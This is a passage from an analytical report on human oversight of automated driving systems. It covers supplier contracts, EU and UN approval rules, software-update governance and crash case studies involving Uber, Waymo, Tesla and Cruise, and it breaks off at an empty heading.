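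Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling at about 43 mph at that moment, the top of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians.

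Removing Uber's one-second delay would not by itself have stopped the car in time. When the ADS recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at once but kept to its jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would still have reached that point at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 24 mph. This rough calculation ignores brake lag. The ADS needed to predict the woman's path earlier as well as brake sooner.

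Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By November 2019 it had changed the parts and the connections between them:

- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on during automated driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed which system takes priority when both send braking commands.
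- Uber removed the one-second delay, and its ADS now braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Two people rode in each car. A camera checked whether the one in the driver's seat was watching the road, sounded a chime if not and alerted a supervisor.

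In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the ADS braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the developer's own test of one known event, so it is weak evidence about other situations. It is more informative that Uber and Volvo were able to solve the radar and braking conflicts within nine months, which suggests they could have done so before testing on public roads.

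### What EU law requires of suppliers

In Europe, the manufacturer must ensure that the other companies manage safety properly. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment to Regulation 2022/1426 replaced point 5.7 of Annex III, Part 2. The amended point requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with every organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy its ADS, to ensure that safety management meets points 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.6 of the same annex. These arrangements may be contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system.

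The rule names service providers and the manufacturer's own sub-organisations as well as contracted suppliers. It therefore appears to apply to a remote centre that answers requests from cars in service, whether the manufacturer owns the centre or hires it. The Tempe crash shows why in-house departments also need clear interfaces.

Point 5.7 could cause disputes because it excludes "vehicle related aspects like 'operation' and 'decommissioning'" from what the arrangements must cover under point 5.1. A remote centre might argue that its daily work is "operation" and therefore excluded. The more natural reading is that the exception concerns the running of the vehicle, and that the arrangements must still cover the centre's training and quality control. A manufacturer can avoid the dispute by writing those duties into the contract.

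The duty in point 5.7 falls on the manufacturer. A supplier that hides a weakness in its camera may be in breach of contract, but the manufacturer has to answer to the approval authority. The manufacturer therefore needs contractual rights strong enough to get the information the authority may demand.

For automated valet parking, the new Annex V makes the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, including for equipment outside the car. If a car park's ceiling sensors guide the car, for example, the manufacturer must ensure that their information stays available, compatible and secure. The manufacturer must also list every safety role in an operating manual, with the persons responsible and their tasks. This sole responsibility covers only compliance with Annex V, so it does not determine who pays compensation after an accident. The amendment contains no equivalent sentence for robotaxis.

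Making the manufacturer solely responsible gives the authority one company to hold to account and prevents the parties from blaming one another. However, the manufacturer may have little control over a car park that another company owns. In that case, it needs the power to suspend the service when the owner fails to maintain the sensors.

### Approving an ADS as a separate unit

Under UN Regulation 185, authorities would approve whole vehicles with regard to their ADS, including cars, lorries, buses and light four-wheelers. A developer that sells the same ADS to three carmakers could face three similar assessments. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and its approval agency, the VCA, submitted a paper on approving the ADS as a separate technical unit, a product with its own type approval that a manufacturer installs in a vehicle.

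According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper draws on rules for lights, tyres, glazing and fuel systems, where suppliers and vehicle manufacturers already divide responsibility. It expects independent audits and fewer repeated assessments. It warns that the requirements may be hard to split, companies may withhold information from one another, and legal responsibility may become unclear. It suggests a flexible approach, with shared requirements for safety management and in-vehicle validation.

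In the school bus example, the ADS developer might then be responsible for recognising the bus, sending the request and checking the reply. The vehicle manufacturer would be responsible for the brakes and for installing the sensors as the approval specifies. But these responsibilities are harder to separate than they are for tyres. If an ADS is designed for brakes that respond within 0.2 seconds and a heavier vehicle's brakes take 0.6, the vehicle travels an extra 5.6 metres at 50 km/h before it begins to slow. This can happen even when both products work exactly as designed. The remote centre also belongs to neither product, so the ADS approval would have to specify the remote support that the system needs.

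Separate approval looks useful for parts of the task that stay the same in every vehicle, such as the wording of the ADS's question. The complete sequence, from detecting the bus to moving off, would still need testing in each vehicle type.

In the same month, the European Commission also proposed amendments to the UN rules that would split operational and design responsibilities between operators and manufacturers, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Both ideas are at an early stage, so for now companies have to divide the work by contract.

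### Dividing the school-bus requirement among five parties

The table below assigns the requirement to five parties. If one company has several of these roles, it should still assign each row to a named manager.

| Party | Duty | Evidence it owes | Data it can see | Changes it must announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception supplier | Report every vehicle that may be a school bus, the state of its signals and a confidence score with an agreed meaning | Miss rates by light, weather, distance and partial cover; known weaknesses | Images of missed and disputed buses | New software or training data; any change in what the scores mean |
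| ADS developer | Send the request, hold the car until a valid answer arrives and reject "pass" if it detects an active signal | Track tests with wrong, late and missing answers; reasons for each threshold | Sensor records, requests and answers | New triggers or wording; a different expected number of requests |
| Vehicle manufacturer | Supply brakes, steering and sensor mountings that meet the needs of the ADS; in the EU, answer to the approval authority | Tests in each vehicle type; the complete safety case | Vehicle faults and every oversight failure that another party reports | New brakes, windscreen or sensor positions |
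| Remote centre | Provide assistants qualified in Texas law, who answer only what the video supports | Rate of wrong "pass" answers in hidden tests; training records; waiting times | The video for each request and what the car did afterwards | New tools, shifts, sites or subcontractors |
| Fleet operator | Choose streets and hours that the ADS and the centre can support; send staff to stranded cars | Records of staffing cover and stranded cars | Live fleet status; school timetables and local traffic rules | New streets or hours; a larger fleet |

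The network provider can be a supplier to the fleet operator, in which case the operator has to give it the limits for delayed or missing video. Whoever draws up the table should check that everything one party needs is listed among another party's duties. For example, the remote centre cannot plan its staffing without the developer's forecast of requests, and the developer cannot make that forecast until the operator has chosen the streets.

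The column on data access is easy to neglect. A perception supplier may never learn that its software missed a stop arm, because the images go to the robotaxi company. Unless the contract requires the company to share those images, the supplier will keep reporting miss rates from its own test images, which may include few low-sun scenes from Austin.

Announcing a change is useful only if the other parties have time to respond. A contract could require 30 days' notice of a planned change and same-day notice of a newly discovered danger. It should also specify who can disable the affected function in the meantime.

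One party must be responsible for the overall result. In Europe, this is normally the vehicle manufacturer, because it applies for approval. In an American robotaxi service, the company that develops the ADS and runs the fleet is usually better placed to take this responsibility. The responsible party should run the complete test with a dummy bus and have the authority to suspend service when the test fails, even if every supplier has met its own targets.

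### Treating the remote centre as a supplier

A remote assistance centre supplies a safety function, as the camera manufacturer does, because a remote assistant who answers that a school bus's signals are off can release a car to pass it. Companies may be tempted to buy the service as they would a call centre, with targets for waiting time and cost per answer, but the contract needs a safety specification and an interface agreement, wherever the centre is located.

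The agreement should specify the required accuracy of answers for each type of question and the conditions under which the centre may refuse to answer. If the video is frozen, "cannot tell" must count as a correct answer, even though it leaves the car waiting.

The way the centre is paid can also discourage careful oversight. If it earns $1 for each completed answer and nothing for a request it passes to a second assistant, it loses income whenever careful staff pass a request on. Paying the centre for the qualified staff it has on duty removes that problem, but the customer then has to check that the centre doesn't leave them idle.

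The centre and the integrator have duties towards each other. The integrator must supply usable video and a clear question, and must tell the centre when an answer later proves wrong. Without that feedback, the centre cannot tell whether a careless assistant or a confusing screen caused the error. If the centre hires a subcontractor for night shifts, the same duties and audit rights must apply to the subcontractor.

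### Trade secrets and audit rights

A supplier has good reasons to keep much of its work secret. Its training data and model may be its most valuable property, and a carmaker that sees them could develop a rival product or pass details to a cheaper supplier. Confidentiality agreements may cover other customers' data, and street images may show identifiable people. A detailed list of the conditions that defeat a camera could also help an attacker.

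Audits also take time. If 12 customers each inspect a supplier twice a year for five days each time, the supplier spends 120 days a year hosting them, often answering the same questions.

The integrator, however, cannot justify a threshold for asking a human without knowing when the camera software is likely to be wrong. It needs the software's error rates, its known weaknesses and the meaning of its scores, but not the source code. If the supplier treats that information as a trade secret, the integrator has to guess how much risk it is passing on.

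A contract can give different people access to different material:

| Material | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Error rates by condition, known weaknesses, meaning of scores | The integrator, before it uses the part and after every change |
| Coverage of the training data, labelling rules, failed internal tests | An independent assessor bound to secrecy, who reports the conclusions to the integrator |
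| Source code and the trained model | The supplier's own staff; an assessor if a serious incident cannot be explained otherwise |
| Records of a crash or an illegal pass | The parties involved and any authority entitled to them |

An assessor can also protect both sides' secrets during a test. The integrator gives the assessor a set of bus scenes that the supplier has never seen, and the assessor runs the supplier's software on them at the supplier's premises. The integrator receives the results but not the model, and the supplier does not keep the scenes. The set may still lack a rare combination of sun angle and dirt on the lens, so the assessor should examine the training data as well.

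Audit rights should cover both planned inspections and those that follow an incident. After a car illegally passes a bus, the integrator should be able to require the supplier and the remote centre to preserve their records the same day. The contract should set a deadline for handing over the records and name someone to settle confidentiality disputes, because a six-month dispute leaves the cause of the incident unknown while the fleet keeps driving.

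Separate approval of an ADS could reduce the number of audits, since one independent audit might serve several carmakers. It could also make secrecy worse if the vehicle manufacturer received a certificate without the limits and assumptions behind it. Negotiators are already considering part of this problem. The European Commission's October proposals include confidentiality rules for sharing in-service monitoring data, and a British list of issues from the same month describes the existing confidentiality provisions as limited in scope, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A certificate for an ADS that relies on remote assistance should at least list the situations in which it may fail to request that assistance.

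## Keeping oversight intact through software updates

Contracts and approvals describe a system at one moment, but companies keep changing its software afterwards. An update can weaken human oversight even if nobody edits the code that sends requests to the remote centre, because that code depends on what the rest of the software detects.

### When the car asks fewer questions

Suppose a robotaxi company installs a new bus classifier, and its cars then send 40% fewer requests about school buses. The request function, the assistants' screens and the rule that the car must wait for an answer have not changed. The classifier may be classifying buses more accurately, or it may be giving higher confidence scores to the same classifications, right and wrong, so that fewer of them fall below the threshold for sending a request.

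Under the school-bus requirement described earlier, requests should fall only if the new classifier correctly rules out more vehicles that aren't school buses or detects more active signals, for which the car waits without asking.

Engineers can check by replaying recorded encounters through both versions and picking out those where only the old version asked. Reviewers who cannot see either version's output then establish what each vehicle was and whether its signals were active, using later video frames or the bus's own cameras. Suppose the old version sent 1,000 requests and 400 of them disappear:

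| What the car had stopped for | New version passes without asking | New version waits without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Not a school bus | 290 | 10 |
| School bus, signals off | 26 | 10 |
| School bus, signals active | 4 | 60 |

The questions were needless in 350 cases, made up of the 290 passes in the first row and the 60 waits in the last. In another 20 cases the car waits when an assistant could have released it, which delays it but endangers nobody. The 26 passes with signals off are lawful, but the car skips a required approval. In the remaining four cases the car drives past a bus that may be loading children, and nobody has the chance to stop it.

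With the old version, assistants who are right 99% of the time would have answered 64 requests about active signals and got about 0.64 of them wrong. The new version makes four illegal passes in the same encounters, about six times as many, yet the company could truthfully report that 99% of the missing requests led to no illegal pass.

The replay should include every recorded bus encounter, not only those that produced a request. It should also count new requests, since a net fall of 400 could mean that 500 disappeared and 100 were added. The remaining 600 requests are probably harder than average, so the company must remeasure its assistants' accuracy. The recordings show only what the cameras captured while the old version was driving. If the new version would have stopped further back, engineers need a simulation or a track test to find out whether it would still have detected the stop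 arm.

### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

In countries that use type approval, UN Regulation 156 governs software updates. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, described the regulation's aim as ensuring that a vehicle's software complies with the type approval and continues to do so. The regulation doesn't bind a robotaxi company that operates only in the United States.

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes by which it plans, checks, documents and delivers updates. For each update, it must then assess the effect on existing approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists three things to check:

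- whether entries in the information package, the technical file behind the approval, need to change;
- whether the existing test results no longer cover the modified vehicle;
- whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its type approval.

An engineer could honestly answer "no" to all three for the new bus classifier. If the technical file states only that the ADS sends a request when its confidence is low, it is still correct. The car may also still pass the dummy-bus test in clear weather. The answer would change if the file contained the confidence threshold, the meaning of the scores and the expected number of requests per 1,000 bus encounters. The EU's form for driverless vehicles already covers the conditions that trigger a request to an operator, so a manufacturer that fills it in precisely makes this kind of change harder to overlook.

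The manufacturer must also keep a record of each update. It covers the update's purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect, which of those have type approval and whether the update affects their compliance. The record must state whether the manufacturer sought approval, how the update may run and under what conditions, and that the software passed its verification and validation. None of these entries specifically concerns the people who oversee the vehicle. A manufacturer can add one that lists any change in what they see, how often they have to act and how long they have to do so.

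The regulation links each vehicle to these records through a software identification number, or RXSWIN. The manufacturer assigns one for each relevant UN regulation. For example, the number for steering software under UN Regulation 79 would begin with "RX79", according to UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. If the vehicle doesn't store these numbers, the manufacturer must declare the vehicle's software versions to the authority and make them readable through the diagnostic port.

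The number changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore run different bus classifiers if the manufacturer judged that the update did not affect the approval. An investigator also needs the exact software build, settings and installation time for each car.

ISO 24089, published in 2023, covers the engineering of software updates, including the company's processes and servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that delivers it. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* calls it the closest standard to UN Regulation 156. UNECE's guidance on the regulation refers to ISO 24089, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that this guidance is not mandatory.

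UNECE's vehicle forum also adopted a 01 series of amendments to UN R156 in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). In 2026 negotiators worked on adding software identification to other rules, including those on driver assistance and automated lane keeping. A later draft would drop the proposed requirement that systems under those two rules comply with the 01 series (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*). The additions would make it easier to trace which software a car was running, but they don't test whether people can still oversee it.

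### Changes that may escape the update process

UN Regulation 156 deals with software in the vehicle. Much of the oversight when a car encounters a school bus takes place outside the vehicle, and a company can change that oversight without updating the car's software.

| Change | Why it may escape | What could happen at the school bus | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote console | It runs on an office computer | Stronger video compression hides a flashing light | Assistants answer the same scenes on both consoles |
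| Question wording | A server may supply the text | "Is the road clear?" replaces "Are the signals active?" | Assistants answer the same scenes with both wordings |
| Staffing rules | There is no software to update | One assistant covers more cars and rushes the replay | Accuracy and waiting times at the busiest hour |
| Assistant training | It is a personnel matter | A shorter course leaves out the rule on turn lanes | A test on local law after the new course |
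| Maps | The company treats them as data | A turn lane appears as a physical divider, so the car doesn't stop | Replay at every place where the map changed |
| Remote settings | An engineer changes a number on a server | A lower threshold stops requests about partly hidden buses | The same review as for new code |

Waymo's recalls show that map changes can affect safety. Its cars were prone to driving into standing water on faster roads, so the company updated their maps and tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy. According to NHTSA, all affected vehicles had this update by 20 April 2026.

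American regulators can ask about such changes, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it designs and starts changes to its remote-assistance interface, and requested the date, reason and software version for every relevant change to the ADS since March 2020. A company that records all the changes in the table under one release number could answer within a day.

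### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's 2025 recall followed a change to one function that altered behaviour elsewhere. The ADS already had features to keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, these features caused no trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus it had stopped for, and drove on.

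Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, which the company later identified as the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. The rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Waymo knows of 12 citations linked to the defect.

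The August release may not explain every incident. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that the city's school district counted six cases since May, three months before the release. Either the cars had another fault or the recalled behaviour began earlier than Waymo believed.

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote that five more incidents had occurred that month after Waymo's updates, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The rollout had ended three days earlier, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Austin officials cited at least three incidents after the rollout was complete.

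Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it eight days later for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

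More incidents followed in 2026, including the one on 12 January that involved a remote assistant's wrong answer. The Austin district had counted 19 incidents when Waymo announced the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January. NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

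NHTSA began its recall query on 6 November 2026 and will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency had not reached a conclusion by late November.

The fix did not end the problem, since most of the incidents that NHTSA counted came after it, but it may have helped. The period after the fix was much longer than the period between the August release and the fix, and the fleet may have met more buses. The useful measure is the rate of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, before and after the fix. NHTSA may be able to calculate this rate, because in December 2025 it asked Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus.

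Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. The first known case of the defect, on 22 September, led to no citation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. He also disputes Waymo's comparison with human drivers. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses may be ten times worse than theirs. He gives no full calculation, and Waymo gives no rates in its public statements, so neither claim is strong evidence.

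### The dispute over halting service

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. A lawyer for the district wrote that one car had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district repeated its request in January.

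Waymo answered that no collisions had occurred, that its cars safely encountered thousands of school buses a week and that they did better than human drivers. If human drivers replaced the robotaxis during those hours, some would pass school buses too, as five did on 12 January. A halt would also have lasted more than eight hours each school day and stopped many trips that went nowhere near a bus.

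The district still had the better argument about what to do while nobody knew whether the fix worked. A software fault can recur in any car that runs the same version, and the company can restrict the whole fleet at once, which it cannot do with human drivers. Waymo also had options short of a full halt. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route around school buses.

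Waymo has since restricted service for other faults. According to NHTSA, it limited freeway driving while it developed a remedy after finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones. In November 2026 it stopped all freeway operations in the United States after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. A company may therefore need to restrict service even when no collision has occurred, and it should decide before a release which events will lead to a restriction.

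### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla used an update to change how its cars check the driver. NHTSA had investigated Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla nevertheless disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

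NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy's five parts:

- an option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two, which also makes the car slow more noticeably if the driver cancels the steering by accident;
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera;
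- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

NHTSA opened a query into the remedy on 25 April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. In nine, the car hit something ahead. In six, it lost grip, and the other five followed an accidental steering override that left the speed control on. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found that the update made no detectable difference to when the warnings started.

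The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road when they received the update, and drivers could change the setting even while driving. After the recall, Tesla also changed part of the remedy by altering the sensitivity and time window of the checks that follow activation. An oversight setting needs the same version history as the driving software, and owners shouldn't be able to switch off a safeguard that the manufacturer relies on.

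Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because the count doesn't show how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked for weekly mileage and warning counts with and without the remedy. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists the update as installed in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, by 28 January 2026. That figure measures installation, not whether drivers became more attentive.

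NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the Autopilot remedy worked. In April 2026 it closed an inquiry into a different Tesla feature, which moves cars remotely in car parks, after several software updates. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software fixes* reports the closure and notes that the agency had upgraded its Full Self-Driving inquiry the month before. Neither decision settles the question about Autopilot.

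### A release procedure

The procedure below applies to any change that could affect oversight, whether or not it includes vehicle software. The hypothetical bus classifier would have to pass every step.

**1. Impact review.** The team that proposes the change answers whether it alters when the ADS asks for help, what the person sees, who answers and how quickly, what the ADS does with the answer, or what the car does if no answer comes. A reviewer from another team checks the answers. If the answer to any of these questions is "yes" or "don't know", the change goes through the remaining steps. For Waymo's August 2025 release, the reviewer would have had to ask which other functions used the new predictions.

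**2. Replay.** Engineers run both versions on past requests, all recorded bus encounters and every known incident. They individually examine each difference where an error could kill someone. They reject the release if it misses a single request and the vehicle then passes a bus with active signals, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

**3. Tests with people.** Remote assistants answer the new mix of requests using the console and wording that the company will use in service. For driver assistance, the testers include drivers used to the old version, since they may expect a warning that now comes later or not at all.

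**4. Staged rollout.** The new version first runs in shadow mode, processing live data while the old version drives. It then drives with a trained person on board, then in a small group of driverless cars, and finally in the whole fleet.

A small group of cars may not reveal a rare failure. Suppose the new version illegally passes one stopped school bus in 2,000, and each car meets two a day. In ten school days, 30 cars would meet 600 buses, and the chance of seeing no illegal pass would be 74%. With 300 cars, that chance would fall to 5%, but the company should expect three illegal passes. It therefore needs earlier signs of trouble, such as missing requests and disagreements between the two versions.

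**5. Stop criteria.** Before the rollout, the company sets the criteria for stopping it and names a duty manager who can do so without asking the release team. The limits here are illustrative.

| What the company sees | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A car passes a bus with active signals | One case | Stop the rollout and keep driverless cars away from school buses |
| A car passes a school bus without the required approval | One case | Stop the rollout and roll back |
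| Requests per 1,000 bus encounters differ from the forecast | More than 10% either way | Pause until engineers can explain the difference |
| Assistants give more wrong "pass" answers in hidden tests | Any increase that repeats in a second test | Pause and check the console and wording |
| Cars fail to upload records of bus encounters | More than 1% of encounters | Pause until the records are complete |

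Engineers should use the replay to forecast how much the classifier will change the number of requests. If they expected 40% fewer requests and the cars send 60% fewer, the rollout pauses, even if nobody has reported an illegal pass.

**6. Rollback.** UL Solutions notes that a manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. Oversight also requires rollback for updates that install correctly but make the car behave worse. The company has to restore the vehicle software, settings, maps, console and question wording together, as a tested set. Otherwise a new console might send the answer "cannot tell" to old software that accepts only "yes" or "no". Cars should change versions while parked, and the company should rehearse the change before the rollout begins.

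If an older version has a security hole or the same fault as the new one, the company has to restrict where and when the cars drive. For a fault involving school buses, it could keep driverless cars off the streets around active stops during pick-up and drop-off until the corrected version has passed the replay, the tests with assistants and a supervised trial.

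## Handling emergencies, lost connections and many requests at once

Even well-tested software depends on a request reaching an available remote assistant who can answer it in time. An exception is a situation where this normal oversight path is missing, too slow or wrong. For example, a robotaxi waiting at a school bus might lose its video link, or its request might be in a queue behind 1,000 others. The company has to settle in advance who decides in such cases and what the car does until then.

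### Five exceptions

| Exception | Who decides | What the vehicle does meanwhile | When stopping is itself the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The ADS brakes; a remote assistant or a responder at the scene decides when the car may move | Stays still with its hazard lights on and opens a video and audio link | Fire, a railway crossing or fast traffic coming from behind |
| Emergency scene or police direction | The officer or fire commander at the scene | Stops short of the scene or leaves by a route the responders allow | The car blocks an ambulance, a hose or a fire station |
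| Lost connection | The ADS, under rules set in advance | Starts nothing that needs approval and drives to a safe stopping place | A tunnel or junction, or a whole fleet losing its signal at once |
| City-wide disruption | The fleet operator's duty manager for the fleet; the ADS at each junction | Takes no new trips and parks away from main roads | Hundreds of cars stop in traffic lanes |
| Vehicle stopped in a dangerous place | The ADS if it can still move safely, then a remote assistant, then a recovery crew | Warns other traffic and keeps looking for a safe way out | From the start, so the decision is whether moving would be worse |

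When several exceptions happen together, their rules may conflict. After a collision on a main road, for example, one rule may require the car to stay still for the injured person while another requires it to move for the traffic behind it. A workable order of priority is anyone touching or underneath the car, then the responders' instructions, then the traffic.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

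Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had a driverless car in San Francisco that stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved again and dragged her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both investigations:

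| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.2 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 s | The car stops, then starts to pull over about 0.05 s later |
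| Within 5 s | Remote assistants in Arizona connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 s | The ADS reacts to wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car was moving out of the traffic lane to reach a minimal risk condition. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the ADS did not recognise that someone was trapped.

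Koopman argues that the Cruise car should have waited briefly for remote assistance before moving. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, so a ten-second wait would have given them a chance to keep the car still. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because of earlier criticism that they blocked traffic.

The remote assistants would have had good reason to stop the car if it had waited for them. One later told a Cruise employee that the woman had been "flung onto hood" and that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. These accounts come from the employee's notes, taken more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant.

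Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called emergency services. A bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classified it as minor, based on information from remote assistance, and took about two hours to raise it to the most serious level. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but according to the Cruise report, at least one employee said the team abandoned it because it required too much manual work.

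News of the dragging spread through the company only at 3:45 a.m., when an engineer worked it out from remote-assistance data. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met regulators later that day.

### What Cruise told regulators

Before the meeting with NHTSA on 3 October, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full video and answer questions, but the video kept freezing or cutting out, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video less than three hours later.

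The written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports and included it only in the 30-day report. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, as Chapman (2024) reported in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full version, but could not establish conclusively which video the department saw. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

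Journalists received a video that left out the dragging, along with a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise's communications staff kept giving out that statement after learning it was wrong.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and coordination. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so its view of the company's motives deserves some caution. Its account of what Cruise left out is stronger evidence, because it rests on the company's own messages and filings.

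### The Santa Monica collision

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes what happened after the Waymo car mentioned earlier struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl walked to the kerb. The remote assistant, in Michigan, called 911 before directing the car to the side of the street, where it stayed until the police arrived.

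That was the right order, but the decision was much easier than the one in San Francisco because the girl had already walked clear. NTSB had not determined the cause of the crash by March 2026, and it did not explain in its account whether the car had to wait for the assistant before moving.

Waymo told Senator Markey that after detecting a collision, its automated driving system pulls over whether or not an operator has confirmed the collision. Waymo aims to alert an operator in about 0.1 seconds, but the operator then needs several seconds to look at the scene. If the car moves before the operator has finished looking and its sensors have missed someone underneath, it could repeat Cruise's error.

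It would be safer to require the car to stay still after any collision with a person or an unidentified object until a human has checked around and beneath it. If the cameras cannot show the area underneath, someone at the scene has to look. The car could move before then only if staying still were clearly more dangerous, as on a railway crossing with a train approaching.

The remote centre also needs a tested way to reach dispatchers in every city it serves. An ordinary 911 call from Michigan would normally go to a dispatcher in Michigan, who would have to transfer it to California.

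### Lost connections and emergency scenes

When the connection fails, the ADS has to act alone, and companies program it to respond differently. Motional's car makes a minimal risk manoeuvre if it loses the link while someone is assisting it, either staying in a safe position or moving to one. Waymo's cars can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If one of Waymo's remote centres fails, Waymo's software reassigns the work to another centre.

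Stopping immediately is simple to test but can leave a car in a bad place. At 50 km/h a car travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds, enough to get through many underpasses where the signal drops. The developer could therefore let the car keep driving briefly, as long as it starts no action that needs approval. A car waiting at a school bus would stay there. When the connection returned, the ADS would discard any answer to the earlier request and send a new request.

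Even with a working connection, a remote assistant may be the wrong person to decide. At an emergency scene, a firefighter can see hoses, casualties and approaching vehicles that the car's cameras may miss. The firefighter's instruction should take priority, and the assistant should carry it out. This part of the response worked after the Cruise crash, when responders spoke to the remote assistants through the car and told them several times to keep it parked.

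Authorities can also mark an emergency scene with a geofence, a digital boundary that driverless cars must respect. California's Assembly Bill 1777 has rules on these boundaries and on communication with responders. A car might not receive the geofence, so its ADS still has to recognise cones, fire engines and an officer's raised hand.

### The San Francisco power failure

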